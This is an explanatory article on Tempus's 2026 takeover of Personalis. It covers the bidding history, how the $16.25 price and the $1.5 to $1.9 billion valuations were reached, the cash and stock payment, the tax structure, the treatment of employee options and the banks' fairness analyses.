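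Tempus says the data it collects is de-identified and that it uses the data to improve doctors' decisions and support research. There is a good case for this, because studies of rare cancers need records from many hospitals, and asking every patient for consent would leave out people who have died or can't be reached, making the results less reliable. Training models on Tempus's own systems should also be safer than sending files to customers, although Tempus presents this mainly as a business advantage. This approach does little to protect files that customers have already downloaded.

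De-identifying the data addresses much of the privacy objection, but not consent or who profits. Asking patients for consent in a short, separate question when the doctor orders the test, with a real option to say no, would go further. The case for asking is especially strong for Personalis's existing patients, who gave their blood and tumor tissue before Tempus owned the company.

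## How did a sales partnership become a takeover?

Tempus became Personalis's sales partner in November 2023, owned nearly a fifth of the company by August 2024, and was selling most of Personalis's tests by 2026. In January 2026, Eric Lefkofsky, Tempus's chief executive, suggested combining the two companies. Between April and July, Tempus raised the price it was willing to discuss from about $9 a share to $16.25. A competitor was considering paying up to $17 a share, but Personalis's board doubted that regulators would let that deal close.

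Most of this history comes from the preliminary merger filing that Tempus submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on August 31, 2026. The filing is marked as incomplete and subject to change. The companies wrote it to ask Personalis's shareholders for their votes, and the losing bidders had no part in writing it. The dates and prices are easier to trust than the explanations, which are the board's own account of its reasons.

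### The 2023 sales agreement

Personalis launched NeXT Personal Dx in October 2023 and wanted a larger company to sell it. The next month it signed an agreement with Tempus, which added the test to its menu and had its salespeople offer it to cancer doctors. Personalis ran the tests, billed insurers and paid Tempus a fee for its services. A week after signing, Personalis told investors that the deal was a cost-effective way to speed up sales and would bring in money for the studies it needed to win insurance coverage.

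Under the agreement, Personalis and Tempus would work only with each other on tumor-informed residual-disease testing in lung cancer. Breast cancer and immunotherapy monitoring would also become exclusive once Personalis had validated the test for those uses. Tempus promised up to $12 million toward clinical studies, due as Personalis reached certain milestones. The contract was to run for five years, after which the companies could agree to renew it a year at a time, according to 1stOncology's *Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* (2023).

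Personalis also gave Tempus warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. They covered 9,218,800 shares at an average of $2.00 each. Personalis's shares closed at $1.65 the day it issued them, so the warrants would be worth exercising only if the price rose. That gave Tempus a reason, besides the fees it earned for selling the test, to make the test a success.

Tempus got no seat on Personalis's board, but Personalis had to tell Tempus if it put itself up for sale or if its board decided to pursue a takeover proposal.

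### A rejected bidder and two new shareholders

The first company to bid for Personalis was a publicly traded competitor that the merger filing calls "Party A". In May 2024 it offered $3.75 a share, payable in its own stock. Within six weeks it had raised its offer to $4.50 plus a possible later payment, then to $7.00 and finally to $7.50. Personalis's board rejected each offer as too low. In April 2026 Personalis's shares were trading at $5.50, $2 below Party A's last offer.

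In late June 2024 Lightspeed Venture Partners, which owned 15.7% of Personalis, reported that someone had tried to buy part of its stake and might seek control by buying more shares on the open market. Personalis suspected Party A. Its board asked its bankers, TD Cowen, to find out quietly who else might be interested. Another public company, "Party B", offered $3.25 a share in cash, plus up to $1.00 more if Personalis met certain targets. The board rejected that offer too. Tempus said it would rather buy a minority stake.

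Tempus bought that stake in August 2024. It exercised all its warrants for about $18.4 million and bought another 3.5 million shares at the market price of $5.07, for about $17.7 million. The warrants gave it a paper gain of about $28 million that day. Personalis and Tempus (2024) announced that Tempus would own about 19.3% of the company and speed up its sales effort, and that Personalis would accept more patient samples. Tempus also gained extra protections in case Personalis sold itself to a Tempus competitor.

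Merck, already a major customer, also paid about $50 million for 16.5% of Personalis in December 2024. The deal gave Merck the right to be told about any sale process and to take part in it. Two of Personalis's business partners then owned roughly a third of the company. Their purchases made it harder for a bidder like Party A to take control without the board's agreement, whether or not the board intended this.

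Both stakes shrank as a percentage when Personalis issued more shares. By July 2026 Merck had about 13% and Tempus about 12%. In September 2025 Personalis had agreed to let Tempus raise its stake to as much as 19.99% by buying shares on the open market, but Tempus seems to have bought few. The 12.7 million shares it acquired in 2024 account for almost all of its holding in 2026.

The companies also expanded their sales partnership agreement five times, in August, September and December 2024 and in July and September 2025.

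### How the standstill worked

The 2023 agreement contained a standstill, a clause that limits how an investor can try to take over a company it has invested in. This one mainly barred Tempus from making a proposal that either company might have to disclose publicly. Tempus also couldn't ask Personalis to waive the rule, but it could privately discuss a possible deal with Personalis's board, chief executive or finance chief.

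In practice, this ruled out a formal offer without the board's approval. An investor that owns more than 5% of a US company and may seek to influence or control it must publish its plans in a Schedule 13D filing, and update the filing if those plans change significantly. Tempus had filed one in July 2024, and a formal offer would probably have required a public update.

For that reason, Tempus made no formal offer until July 19, 2026, the day before the companies signed. Until then, its bankers at Morgan Stanley mentioned "indicative values" that Tempus might be able to reach, and repeatedly said that Tempus could not prepare a proposal without approval from Personalis's board.

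The clause let the board control when the talks became public. This was useful because a leak could move both companies' share prices, and both sides expected Tempus to pay for much of the deal in shares. But Tempus could withdraw an informal figure at any time, and in early July it left the talks.

### The prices on the table

Both bidders changed their figures several times. The merger filing gives Personalis's market price for only some of the dates.

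| Date in 2026 | Bidder | Price per share | Personalis's market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | Tempus | about $9 | $5.50 on April 28 |
| May 27 | Tempus | $11.00 | about $9 |
| June 17 | Party A | about $12.82 | about $12 on June 5 |
| June 18 | Tempus | $13.75, of which $2.25 depended on later results | |
| June 22 | Tempus | $15.00 | |
| June 30 | Party A | $16.23 | |
| July 10 | Party A | $18.00 to $20.75 | $14.07 |
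| July 13 | Tempus | $16.25 | |
| July 16 | Party A | no more than $17.00 | $14.68 |
| July 19 | Tempus | $16.25, as a formal offer | |

Personalis's board later said the talks had produced five price increases from Tempus, but its own chronology lists four. Tempus's offer rose by about 80% from April to July, while Personalis's share price rose by about 167% between April 28 and July 16. Much of the improvement in the offer therefore came from the share price rising each month, which forced any buyer to bid more. By mid-July the board's bankers thought that takeover speculation had inflated the shares.

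### January to April: the board refuses to name a price

Lefkofsky told Chris Hall, Personalis's chief executive, in November 2025 that Tempus might be interested in a deal, but he didn't mention a price and the board did nothing. Lefkofsky again raised the idea of combining the companies when the two met at a healthcare conference on January 14, 2026. Personalis's shares were at around $10. They agreed that the partnership probably couldn't continue as it was, and that the companies would have to move closer together or rely on each other less.

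Personalis would have had to hire its own sales force to rely less on Tempus. The board discussed this dependence repeatedly as it considered what to do.

Later in January, Morgan Stanley asked Personalis to suggest a price range, but the board refused. The shares had fallen to about $8 by early February, and the directors didn't want the talks to start from that price. They told Tempus they would discuss only a price well above the January 14 level.

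The board also decided not to contact other buyers yet. News of a search might leak and upset Tempus, whose goodwill Personalis would need if it stayed independent. The most likely buyers were also competitors, so letting them examine the company could give away commercial secrets. Instead, the board let Tempus see some of Personalis's internal information, hoping it would then offer a good price.

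On April 23 Lefkofsky suggested a premium of 35 to 40%, but didn't say what share price it would be based on. The board took this to mean about $9 a share, based on recent trading. Even with the premium, that was less than the shares had cost in January.

Personalis's directors didn't think this was a good time to sell. Medicare had agreed to pay for NeXT Personal in two situations, and the company expected more approvals soon, yet its shares had fallen to $5.50. The directors still liked Tempus as a buyer, partly because Tempus's shares had fallen too and might recover after Personalis's shareholders received some of them.

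So the board asked for a price in the mid-teens, nearly three times the market price. It was willing to take part of this as a contingent value right, an extra payment due if the company reached a milestone after the sale. New Medicare approvals could have served as milestones. Tempus also suggested buying Personalis in stages at rising prices. The board rejected this idea then and again in May, when it called the structure too complex.

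### May and June: a rising share price and a second bidder

Personalis won two more Medicare approvals in May, and its shares recovered to about $9. On May 27 Tempus indicated a price of $11 a share, roughly 70% in stock and the rest in cash. This was $2 more than in April, but only about 22% above the new market price.

The board refused again. Personalis had already secured those approvals and expected no similar milestones soon, so a contingent payment was less useful for closing the gap. The directors now wanted as much money as possible up front.

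By June 5 the shares were trading at around $12, above any price Tempus had suggested. Hall left that day's board meeting to take a call from Party A's chief executive, who was considering an offer in stock. Party A had been in touch since January, but Hall had warned it in April that regulators might oppose a merger of two competitors.

The directors discussed inviting Party A to bid but decided to hear from Tempus first. They doubted that Tempus would raise its offer without a specific target, so they asked for $15 a share, all up front. That price was at the low end of the mid-teens they had requested in April, and they had weighed it against the growing competition in residual-disease testing and Personalis's reliance on Tempus. Morgan Stanley replied that $15 was higher than Tempus had thought achievable.

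On June 17, Party A made a new proposal by phone of $1.5 billion, which Personalis's bankers calculated as about $12.82 a share. Tempus came back a day later with an offer of $13.75 a share, with $11.50 paid at closing and a contingent payment of $2.25. It also wanted Personalis to have at least $175 million in cash when the deal closed.

On June 19 the board decided to hold a competitive sale. Management argued that staying independent would mean building a sales force and offering a wider range of tests. Personalis would have to issue many new shares to pay for this, leaving current shareholders with a smaller stake. The board also considered how Tempus might react when it learned that Personalis was looking for other buyers, but accepted that risk with two bidders already interested.

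They invited Party B to take part and notified Merck and another company, "Party C", as existing contracts required. Neither Merck nor Party C wanted to buy Personalis. The bankers told Tempus, Party A and Party B that Personalis would consider a deal at $15 up front.

Within three days, Tempus and Party A had both said they could reach $15 a share. Tempus said this was the most it could pay and asked Personalis to negotiate only with it. Personalis's board found the price attractive but did not expect to agree to exclusive talks. It told Party A that $15 was no longer enough, and on June 30 Party A offered $16.23 a share in stock.

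### July: Tempus leaves and returns

On July 2, Personalis asked all three companies for their best prices by July 10, and its bankers warned Tempus that it would probably have to beat $15. The Personalis board knew this might drive Tempus away. Tempus suspended the talks the same day.

No one made a firm offer by the deadline. Party B dropped out because it couldn't pay much more than the market price, which was $14.07 at the close on July 10. Party A gave a range of $18.00 to $20.75 a share, all in stock, and asked for five more days to settle on a price. Its chief executive told Hall that it expected to meet the high end.

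The directors weren't sure they believed this. They thought Party A might settle at the bottom of its range, and suspected it might only want to disrupt a sale to someone else, not buy Personalis. They decided to bring Tempus back, and on July 11 their bankers told Morgan Stanley that Personalis was evaluating a competing proposal above $20 and that the board would ask Tempus for an offer at $17.50. On July 13 Tempus indicated $16.25 and again said its figure was the highest it could manage.

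The message about $20 was accurate only for the upper part of Party A's range. Five days later, Party A's chief executive told Hall that its board would not approve a price above $17.00. The filing doesn't explain the change. Tempus had already raised its offer by $1.25 a share, possibly because it expected a competing bid, which never came.

News of the talks also got out on July 16. Osborne (2026), in *Tempus finds time right for $1.5B Personalis MRD grab*, described speculation that Merck and other shareholders might take over Personalis, but Merck had told the company by the end of June that it wasn't interested.

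### Why the board chose $16.25 over $17

Party A's price of $17 a share was 75 cents higher than Tempus's, but Personalis's board thought the offer was worth less because the deal might fail. Party A and Personalis sold competing products, and antitrust regulators can sue to block a merger that would reduce competition. Even if regulators allowed the deal, the process could take a long time, and Personalis would need money to operate in the meantime.

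Party A's chief executive had said in June that regulatory approval didn't look like a significant obstacle. Party A was also willing to pay Personalis $200 million if the deal fell through for regulatory reasons. The board wanted stronger commitments than Party A had offered on selling off businesses, going to court and financing Personalis during the regulatory review.

A simple calculation shows how the lower bid can be the better one. If p is the chance that a deal closes, B is the bid and F is what a share would be worth if the deal failed, then the expected value of a share is

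p × B + (1 − p) × F

Suppose, as an invented example, that shares would fall to $10 after a failed deal with either buyer and that Tempus's deal has a 95% chance of closing. Tempus's $16.25 offer is then worth about $15.94 a share. Party A's $17 offer is worth more only if its deal has at least an 85% chance of closing. Including the $200 million payment, which would be worth about $1.70 a share if that deal failed, lowers the required chance to about 80%. A longer wait would raise it, because money received later is worth less.

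Personalis's bankers had made a similar comparison on July 10, when they told the board that $17.50 from Tempus would probably be worth more than $20.75 from Party A. That implies a discount of at least about 16% on Party A's price. At the same discount, Party A's final offer of $17 would be worth no more than about $14.34, well below $16.25. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely regulators were to block a deal with Party A, and no regulator ever ruled on one.

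Party A's board also required Personalis to obtain a waiver from Party C, which had certain rights under an existing contract if Personalis changed hands. The directors thought getting the waiver would cause delay and might be impossible on reasonable terms. Party A also never put its final price in writing.

The Personalis board discussed staying independent again on July 16 and July 18 and decided that Tempus's price was worth more. Its reasons were much the same as in June, including stronger competitors, the need for new capital and the company's reliance on Tempus as its main seller. That reliance was partly a result of the 2023 agreement, which had let Personalis reach doctors without paying for a large sales force and had made independence expensive by 2026.

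Personalis tried to protect the sales agreement during the talks. On July 1 Tempus asked to change the agreement's financial terms and the protections that applied if Personalis was sold. Personalis's board refused the next day and again on July 16. If Personalis had accepted worse terms and the merger had then failed, it would still have depended on Tempus to sell its test.

### The final weekend and Merck's vote

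On Saturday, July 18, Personalis's board decided to invite an offer from Tempus. Tempus then asked to change the payment terms to give it the option of paying up to half of the price in cash. On Sunday Personalis's lawyers sent a waiver of the standstill, good until Tuesday night, and Tempus delivered its first written offer, at $16.25 a share. Personalis's directors unanimously approved the merger that day, after two banks gave opinions that the price was fair. The companies finished negotiating early on Monday, July 20, and announced the deal before the stock market opened.

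Merck signed a separate agreement that Monday to vote for the merger. It would have had to vote yes even if Personalis's board had withdrawn its recommendation because of a better offer. Merck had a good financial reason to support the deal, since the stake it bought for about $50 million in 2024 was worth roughly $230 million at the deal price.

Tempus also had to vote its shares in favor. Together the two companies held about 25% of Personalis shares. The merger needed a majority of all shares, so it would pass with the support of about a third of the rest. On November 30 it received 79.3 million votes, or about 73% of all shares, according to secwatch.observer.

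## What were Personalis shareholders paid, and why are three prices quoted?

Tempus paid $16.25 for each Personalis share it didn't already own, about 39% of it in cash and the rest in Tempus stock. Someone with 1,000 shares received roughly $6,270 in cash and 150 Tempus shares. The three published prices for the deal differ in what they include. The $1.9 billion price is the value of all Personalis's shares, the $1.7 billion price subtracts the company's cash, and the $1.5 billion price also leaves out the shares Tempus already owned.

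### From $1.9 billion to $1.5 billion

The two companies' law firms gave different prices for the deal. *Personalis to be Acquired by Tempus AI for $1.9 Billion*, published by Personalis's law firm, Cooley, uses the highest of the three prices and describes it as equity value. Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Tempus, put the deal at $1.5 billion.

Equity value is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares, including those that employees can get through stock options and similar awards. Personalis had 108.4 million shares outstanding in mid-October, according to secwatch.observer. At $16.25 each, those shares are worth $1.76 billion. An equity value of $1.9 billion would require another eight or nine million shares, most of which probably come from employees' awards.

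A fee in the merger agreement suggests that a more exact figure may be $1.92 billion. Personalis would have owed Tempus $76,806,179 if its board had withdrawn its support and Tempus had then ended the agreement. Companies often set such fees as a percentage of equity value, and this one is 4% of $1.92 billion.

Tempus pays $1.92 billion but also gets Personalis's $213 million in cash, so the business itself costs about $1.71 billion. Any debt would raise that figure, but it already closely matches the $1.7 billion "total transaction value" in Tempus's July slides, which don't show the calculation.

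The last step is to subtract Tempus's own stake, the 12.7 million shares it acquired in 2024. At $16.25 each, they were worth $207 million, which MedCity News rounded to $200 million.

| | Amount | Remaining total |
|---|---|---|
| All shares and employee awards at $16.25 | $1.92 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Minus Personalis's cash and short-term investments at the end of June | $0.21 billion | $1.71 billion |
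| Minus the shares Tempus already owned | $0.21 billion | $1.50 billion |

The $1.7 billion figure is best for comparing Personalis with other companies because it doesn't depend on who the buyer was. The $1.5 billion figure slightly understates the cost of the purchase, because Tempus gave up the chance to sell its existing stake when it completed the merger. It had paid only about $36 million for those shares but could have sold them for much more.

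The $1.5 billion figure also differs from what shareholders received. Shareholders other than Tempus owned about 95.7 million shares, worth $1.55 billion at the deal price, and employees' awards added to that. A secwatch.observer summary of Tempus's closing filing put the payment at about $600 million in cash and $900 million in stock. At the October share count, the stock comes to about $955 million. The summary's $900 million may have come from subtracting $600 million from $1.5 billion, but the $1.5 billion price excludes Personalis's cash, which the payment to shareholders also covered.

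Personalis also had less cash by December, since it had been using about $8 million a month. Five months at that rate would add $40 million to the net price, which would still round to $1.5 billion.

### How many Tempus shares for one Personalis share

Tempus promised Personalis shareholders a dollar value, so the number of Tempus shares they would get depended on Tempus's share price. The exchange ratio, meaning the number of Tempus shares given for each Personalis share, followed this rule, where T is Tempus's average share price:

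- If T is above $48.42, the ratio is 16.25 ÷ T.
- If T is $48.42 or lower, the ratio is 0.3356.

The average covered 15 trading days and gave more weight to prices at which more shares changed hands. It left out the last trading day before closing, so for a closing on Tuesday, December 1, the period ran from November 6 to November 27. Averaging kept any one unusual day from changing the payment much.

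The table shows what 1,000 Personalis shares would have brought at different Tempus prices if Tempus had paid entirely in stock. The last column uses the October share count and leaves out employees' awards.

| Tempus's average price | Exchange ratio | Tempus shares received | Their value | New shares Tempus issues in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80.00 | 0.2031 | 203 | $16,250 | 19.4 million |
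| $60.00 | 0.2708 | 271 | $16,250 | 25.9 million |
| $48.42 | 0.3356 | 336 | $16,250 | 32.1 million |
| $46.00 | 0.3356 | 336 | $15,438 | 32.1 million |
| $40.00 | 0.3356 | 336 | $13,424 | 32.1 million |

If Tempus's price fell from $80 to $60, Personalis shareholders would still get $16,250. Tempus would have to issue a third more shares, so its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the combined company.

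Below an average of $48.42, the number of shares stopped rising, so Personalis shareholders bore any further fall. At $46 they would have received 5% less than the promised value. Below $46, Personalis could cancel the merger, but only between the final calculation of the ratio and 8 a.m. on the closing day. It could also go ahead and accept the lower value, so $46 was not a guaranteed minimum.

According to Tempus, its shares closed below $46 several times between the announcement and the end of August. Those few days weren't enough to let Personalis cancel, because only the 15-day average share price just before the deal closed counted. By November the shares had recovered to well above $46.

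Personalis shareholders gained nothing from the recovery in Tempus's share price before closing. At the final average price of about $66.46, a fixed ratio of 0.3356 would have given them $22.30 in Tempus stock for each Personalis share. They received $16.25, and the recovery benefited Tempus's existing shareholders because Tempus issued fewer new shares. The formula protected Personalis shareholders from a moderate fall in Tempus's price but not from a severe one, and in return they gave up any gain before closing.

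### Tempus's option to pay cash

Tempus could choose to pay cash for up to half of the Personalis shares. The cash had to go to all shareholders in the same proportion, so an individual couldn't ask for more cash or more stock. Tempus had to decide before the third business day ahead of closing.

The cash price was always $16.25 a share. While Tempus's average share price stayed above $48.42, the stock payment was worth the same amount. Below that, paying in stock was cheaper for Tempus. At an average price of $40, for example, it could have given $13.42 in stock for each Personalis share instead of $16.25 in cash. Personalis shareholders would have wanted cash most when Tempus had a financial reason to pay in stock, though Tempus might still have chosen cash if it thought the market was undervaluing its shares.

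Tempus paid cash for 36,923,077 shares. That is $600 million divided by $16.25, so Tempus probably chose the amount of cash first and calculated the number of shares from it. These shares were about 39% of those that other investors owned, well below the limit.

### What a holder of 1,000 shares received

The final exchange ratio was 0.2445. Dividing $16.25 by that ratio gives the average Tempus price of about $66.46. A shareholder with 1,000 Personalis shares would have received approximately:

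| Form of payment | Personalis shares exchanged | Amount received | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 386 | $16.25 a share | $6,272 |
| Tempus stock | 614 | 150 whole shares | $9,969 |
| Cash for the leftover fraction of a Tempus share | | 0.14 of a share | $9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $16,250 |

The split between cash and stock uses the October share count, so the actual amounts may differ by a few dollars.

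The 150 Tempus shares were worth $9,969 at the average price, but a shareholder who sold them right away would have received the market price. If Tempus had been trading 5% below its average, the shares would have sold for about $500 less. For a shareholder who kept them, their value rose and fell with Tempus's share price.

Early voters had to vote without knowing the ratio. The averaging period ended on the Friday before the Monday vote, so anyone who waited until Monday could have calculated the ratio, assuming the merger would close on Tuesday.

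### Borrowing the cash

Tempus borrowed $500 million of the $600 million on November 30. Of that, $385 million came from term loans and $115 million from a revolving credit line, which a company can repay and borrow from again. Ares Capital, an American investment company that lends to businesses, led the credit agreement, which Tempus had signed on November 25.

The term loans are senior and secured. If Tempus can't repay them, the lenders have a claim on the assets it pledged and are entitled to be repaid before lower-ranking creditors and shareholders.

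Ares was already the administrative agent for a Tempus credit agreement, handling payments and communication between Tempus and its lenders (Tempus AI, 2025). Tempus changed the terms of that agreement in February 2025 as it completed its purchase of Ambry Genetics, a genetic testing company.

The remaining $100 million of the cash payment presumably came from Tempus's own funds. In the July announcement, Personalis said the money would come from cash on hand and borrowing. Tempus also got whatever cash Personalis had left, probably around $170 million.

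The closing summary from secwatch.observer gives no interest rate or repayment date for the loans. At a hypothetical rate of 9%, Tempus would pay $45 million a year in interest on $500 million, more than four times the roughly $10 million a year that Personalis's clinical tests were bringing in by mid-2026.

Because Tempus paid part of the price in cash, it issued about 14.4 million new shares for the rest of Personalis's stock, instead of the about 23.4 million that an all-stock deal would have required. The difference is about nine million shares (36.9 million multiplied by 0.2445). Both totals exclude employees' awards.

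Whether this was a good choice depends largely on what happens to Tempus's share price. If the price doubles from $66.46, the nine million shares would be worth $1.2 billion, and Tempus's existing shareholders will be glad the company paid $600 million in cash instead. If the price halves, the shares would be worth only $300 million. Tempus would still owe the loans and the interest, and Personalis may still be losing money.

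### Two mergers and a tax bill

Tempus bought Personalis through two back-to-back mergers. It had created two companies for them on July 17, three days before signing the merger agreement. One of them, Aviary Development, merged into Personalis, making Personalis a Tempus subsidiary. Personalis then merged into the other, Toucan Development, which the agreement renamed Personalis, LLC.

The deal used two mergers to let shareholders postpone some of their tax. US law generally allows this when a merger counts as a "reorganization," in which the old owners keep a large enough interest in the combined business by taking the buyer's stock. The merger with Aviary alone would not have qualified with this much cash, because in that kind of merger the buyer must use its own voting stock to acquire at least 80% of the company. If the tax authorities treat the two mergers as a single deal, stock usually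 needs to make up only about 40% of the price. The merger agreement would have automatically reduced the cash if there had been too much for the deal to qualify.

Starting with the Aviary merger generally avoids an extra tax. If Tempus had merged Personalis directly into Toucan and the deal had failed to qualify, the authorities could have taxed Personalis as if it had sold all its assets, as well as taxing its shareholders.

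If the deal qualifies, a US shareholder owes tax on the smaller of the total gain and the cash received. A shareholder who lost money can't claim the loss yet. The table applies these rules to three people who each owned 1,000 shares, ignoring the few dollars paid for fractional shares. MedCity News reported that Personalis first sold shares to the public at $17.

| When the shareholder bought | Price paid per share | Gain or loss on 1,000 shares | Taxable gain now |
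|---|---|---|---|
| Initial public offering, 2019 | $17.00 | $750 loss | none |
| April 28, 2026 | $5.50 | $10,750 gain | $6,272 |
| July 10, 2026 | $14.07 | $2,180 gain | $2,180 |

The April buyer can postpone tax on the other $4,478 of gain until she sells her Tempus shares. The 2019 buyer's loss generally carries over to his Tempus shares, so he may be able to use it when he sells them. The tax authorities may treat part of some shareholders' gains as a dividend.

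If Tempus had paid entirely in stock, the April buyer would have owed almost no tax right away. Because Tempus used some cash, part of her tax bill came due sooner, but she also received money to pay it.

Personalis could refuse to close unless it received a legal opinion, from Cooley or another law firm, that the deal qualified. The opinion doesn't bind the Internal Revenue Service, and the companies didn't plan to ask the agency for a ruling. If the agency disagreed, US shareholders would generally have to count their whole gain or loss for tax purposes in the year of the merger.

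### Employees' options and stock awards

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a set price. Personalis employees whose options had a price above $16.25 received nothing for them. The treatment of the other options depended on whether they had vested, meaning the employee had worked long enough to use them.

Suppose an employee had 1,000 options to buy Personalis shares at $5 each. They were worth $11.25 apiece, or $11,250 altogether.

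If the options had vested, Tempus replaced them with stock of the same value. Dividing their $11,250 value by $16.25 gives about 692 Personalis shares, which became about 169 Tempus shares. The employee didn't have to pay the $5 exercise price because the $11,250 already excluded it.

Unvested options became options on about 244 Tempus shares, exercisable at about $20.45 each, with the same vesting schedule. At Tempus's average price of $66.46, these were also worth about $11,250, but the employee had to stay at the company until they vested. This gave Tempus a way to keep Personalis's staff without paying them everything at closing.

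Former employees and outside directors received stock for all their valuable options, vested or not. Directors' restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, vested in full at closing and turned into Tempus stock. Other employees' units became Tempus units and kept their vesting schedules.

Some Personalis staff also had stock units that depended on meeting performance targets. At closing, these staff received Tempus stock in proportion to how much of the performance period had passed. For example, if eight months of a 12-month period had passed, two thirds of the unvested units vested. The rest became Tempus units that vest every quarter until the original period ends, with no performance targets.

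## Was the price fair?

$16.25 a share was probably a fair price for Personalis shareholders. The premium over the market price was modest, but $16.25 was near or above the top of every range in the main valuations by the board's banks. Investors unconnected with Tempus also voted for the deal by a wide margin. For Tempus the price was high, at about 17 times Personalis's yearly revenue, and the acquisition will pay off only if the residual-disease test becomes a large business. The merger agreement made it hard for anyone to bid more after July 20, though Personalis had already tried to get a higher price from a rival.

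### Five premiums for one price

A premium is the percentage by which an offer exceeds the market price. Webull's *Tempus AI Slides as Investors Weigh $1.5 Billion Personalis Acquisition* (2026) gave two premiums, 6% and 28%. The premium is very different when calculated from other starting dates.

| Market price of Personalis in 2026 | Price | Premium at $16.25 |
|---|---|---|
| April 28 | $5.50 | 195% |
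| Average over the 30 trading days to July 16 | $12.72 | 28% |
| July 15, at the close | $15.79 | 3% |
| July 16, just before the first report of the talks | $14.68 | 11% |
| July 17, the last close before the announcement | about $15.39 | 6% |

The 195% and 6% premiums differ because the share price nearly tripled in 11 weeks. Part of the rise came from two new Medicare approvals in May, which made Personalis more valuable whoever owned it. The 195% premium includes that gain, so it overstates how much extra Tempus paid. The 6% premium is too low because people buying on July 17 already expected a takeover.

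The size of the premium depends on which day counts as the last normal day of trading. Personalis's board used the price at 3:27 p.m. on July 16, minutes before a news site reported the talks. Morgan Stanley, which advised Tempus, used the close on July 15. The shares fell 7% between those times, so the board's choice makes the premium look larger.

The 28% premium is the most useful of the five because, judging by the market's reaction, takeover hopes had probably inflated the July price. In the five trading days after the announcement, Personalis closed at an average of $12.38, according to Tempus's merger filing. While a deal is pending, the target's shares should trade between what the deal will pay and what the company would be worth without it. Tempus's shares had fallen, which lowered the value of the deal, but they would have had to drop to about $37 to make it worth only $12.38.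 Unless investors expected that, they must have thought Personalis was worth less than $12.38 on its own.

That premium was still modest. Centerview, one of the two banks advising Personalis's board, looked at what buyers had paid for similar companies and chose a range of 20% to 60% above the 30-day average. For Personalis, that meant $15.25 to $20.35 a share. Tempus's price was near the bottom of that range. A similar comparison based on the July 16 price gave $16.15 to $22.75. Centerview showed the board both ranges only as background to its main valuations.

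### Two forecasts of the same business

Premiums compare an offer with the market price, which may itself be wrong. Banks therefore also estimate a company's value from the cash it might produce, a method called discounted cash flow. They forecast the cash for each year and reduce the later amounts, because money is worth less the longer it takes to arrive and the less certain it is:

value today = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + C₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

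C₁ is the cash from the first year, C₂ is the cash from the second, and so on, and r is the discount rate. $100 due in ten years is worth about $30 today at a rate of 12.8%, and about $20 at 17.75%. The banks assume that cash grows at a steady rate forever after the forecast ends.

Each company's management made its own forecast, in millions of dollars. Cash flow here means the cash left after taxes and investment but before interest.

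| Year | Revenue, Personalis's forecast | Revenue, Tempus's forecast | Cash flow, Personalis's forecast | Cash flow, Tempus's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90 | 79 | −125 | −112 |
| 2028 | 272 | 172 | −66 | −110 |
| 2030 | 758 | 333 | 6 | −56 |
| 2034 | 2,240 | 1,127 | 415 | 43 |
| 2039 | 3,467 | 3,539 | 708 | 653 |

Tempus had seen Personalis's revenue forecasts through 2030 and cut the 2030 figure by more than half in its own forecast. It expected Personalis to use up cash until 2033, four years longer than Personalis expected. Yet the two forecasts nearly agree on revenue for 2039, at around 40 times the amount expected for 2026. Neither management can know much about 2039, and both forecasts depend on insurers paying for far more tests than they did in mid-2026.

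Personalis's forecast also assumed that if the company stayed independent, it would raise $525 million by selling new shares between 2026 and 2029. Those sales would have left existing shareholders owning a smaller percentage of the company.

### What the board's banks found

Centerview and TD Cowen each gave the board a fairness opinion, a written view that the price was financially fair to shareholders. Both used Personalis's forecast. They also valued the company by applying revenue multiples (company value divided by revenue) from similar companies and past takeovers.

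| Bank | Method | Multiples or discount rates | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centerview | Similar companies, 2026 revenue | 9 to 16 | $8.95–$14.15 |
| Centerview | Past takeovers, next year's revenue | 6 to 15 | $7.75–$16.05 |
| Centerview | Discounted cash flow | 16.5% to 19% | $11.05–$16.75 |
| TD Cowen | Similar companies, 2026 revenue | 5.06 to 14.58 | $6.17–$13.29 |
| TD Cowen | Similar companies, 2027 revenue | 4.57 to 12.10 | $7.80–$16.66 |
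| TD Cowen | Past takeovers, past year's revenue | 6.15 to 15.19 | $5.66–$10.81 |
| TD Cowen | Past takeovers, next year's revenue | 5.52 to 13.24 | $7.31–$14.41 |
| TD Cowen | Discounted cash flow | 19% to 21% | $10.56–$12.65 |

The price of $16.25 is above six of the eight ranges and close to the top of the other two.

The valuation depends partly on which companies Personalis is compared with. Centerview chose eight, including the cancer-test makers GRAIL and Caris Life Sciences. It left out Natera and Guardant Health, which both sell residual-disease tests, but TD Cowen included them. Even at the highest multiple on TD Cowen's list, 18.28 times 2026 revenue, Personalis would be worth a little under $16 a share.

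The cash flow estimates are easier to dispute. TD Cowen's range fell from $11.19–$15.05 in February to $10.56–$12.65 in July, while the share price roughly doubled. The bank had changed its discount rates and received updated forecasts. Centerview raised its discount rates too, but also raised its assumed long-term growth, to between 5% and 7% a year. A company that grew at 7% forever would eventually outgrow the economy, so the upper end of Centerview's range is generous.

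### What Tempus's bank found

Morgan Stanley told Tempus's board that the price was fair to Tempus. Using Tempus's lower forecast, it calculated a discounted cash flow value of $17.00 to $28.55 a share, higher than either of the other banks got with that method. Comparing Personalis with similar companies gave $6.80 to $16.80, and comparing the deal with past takeovers gave $5.15 to $17.85. Tempus's price is near the top of both of these ranges, so only the cash flow analysis makes Personalis look cheap.

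The discount rate explains most of the difference. Morgan Stanley used 11.8% to 13.8%, far below the 16.5% to 21% that the other two banks used for the same company. This table roughly estimates each forecast's value at the midpoint of Morgan Stanley's rates and of Centerview's. The estimates assume 4% growth after the forecast ends, 118 million shares and no new share sales, and they ignore the tax savings from past losses.

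| | Discounted at 12.8% | Discounted at 17.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Personalis's forecast | about $25 a share | about $12 a share |
| Tempus's forecast | about $20 a share | about $8 a share |

Tempus paid about twice what Personalis was worth if Tempus's own forecast is discounted at Centerview's rate. The price was a bargain at Morgan Stanley's discount rate, but nearly nine tenths of the value of the business then comes from the years after 2040.

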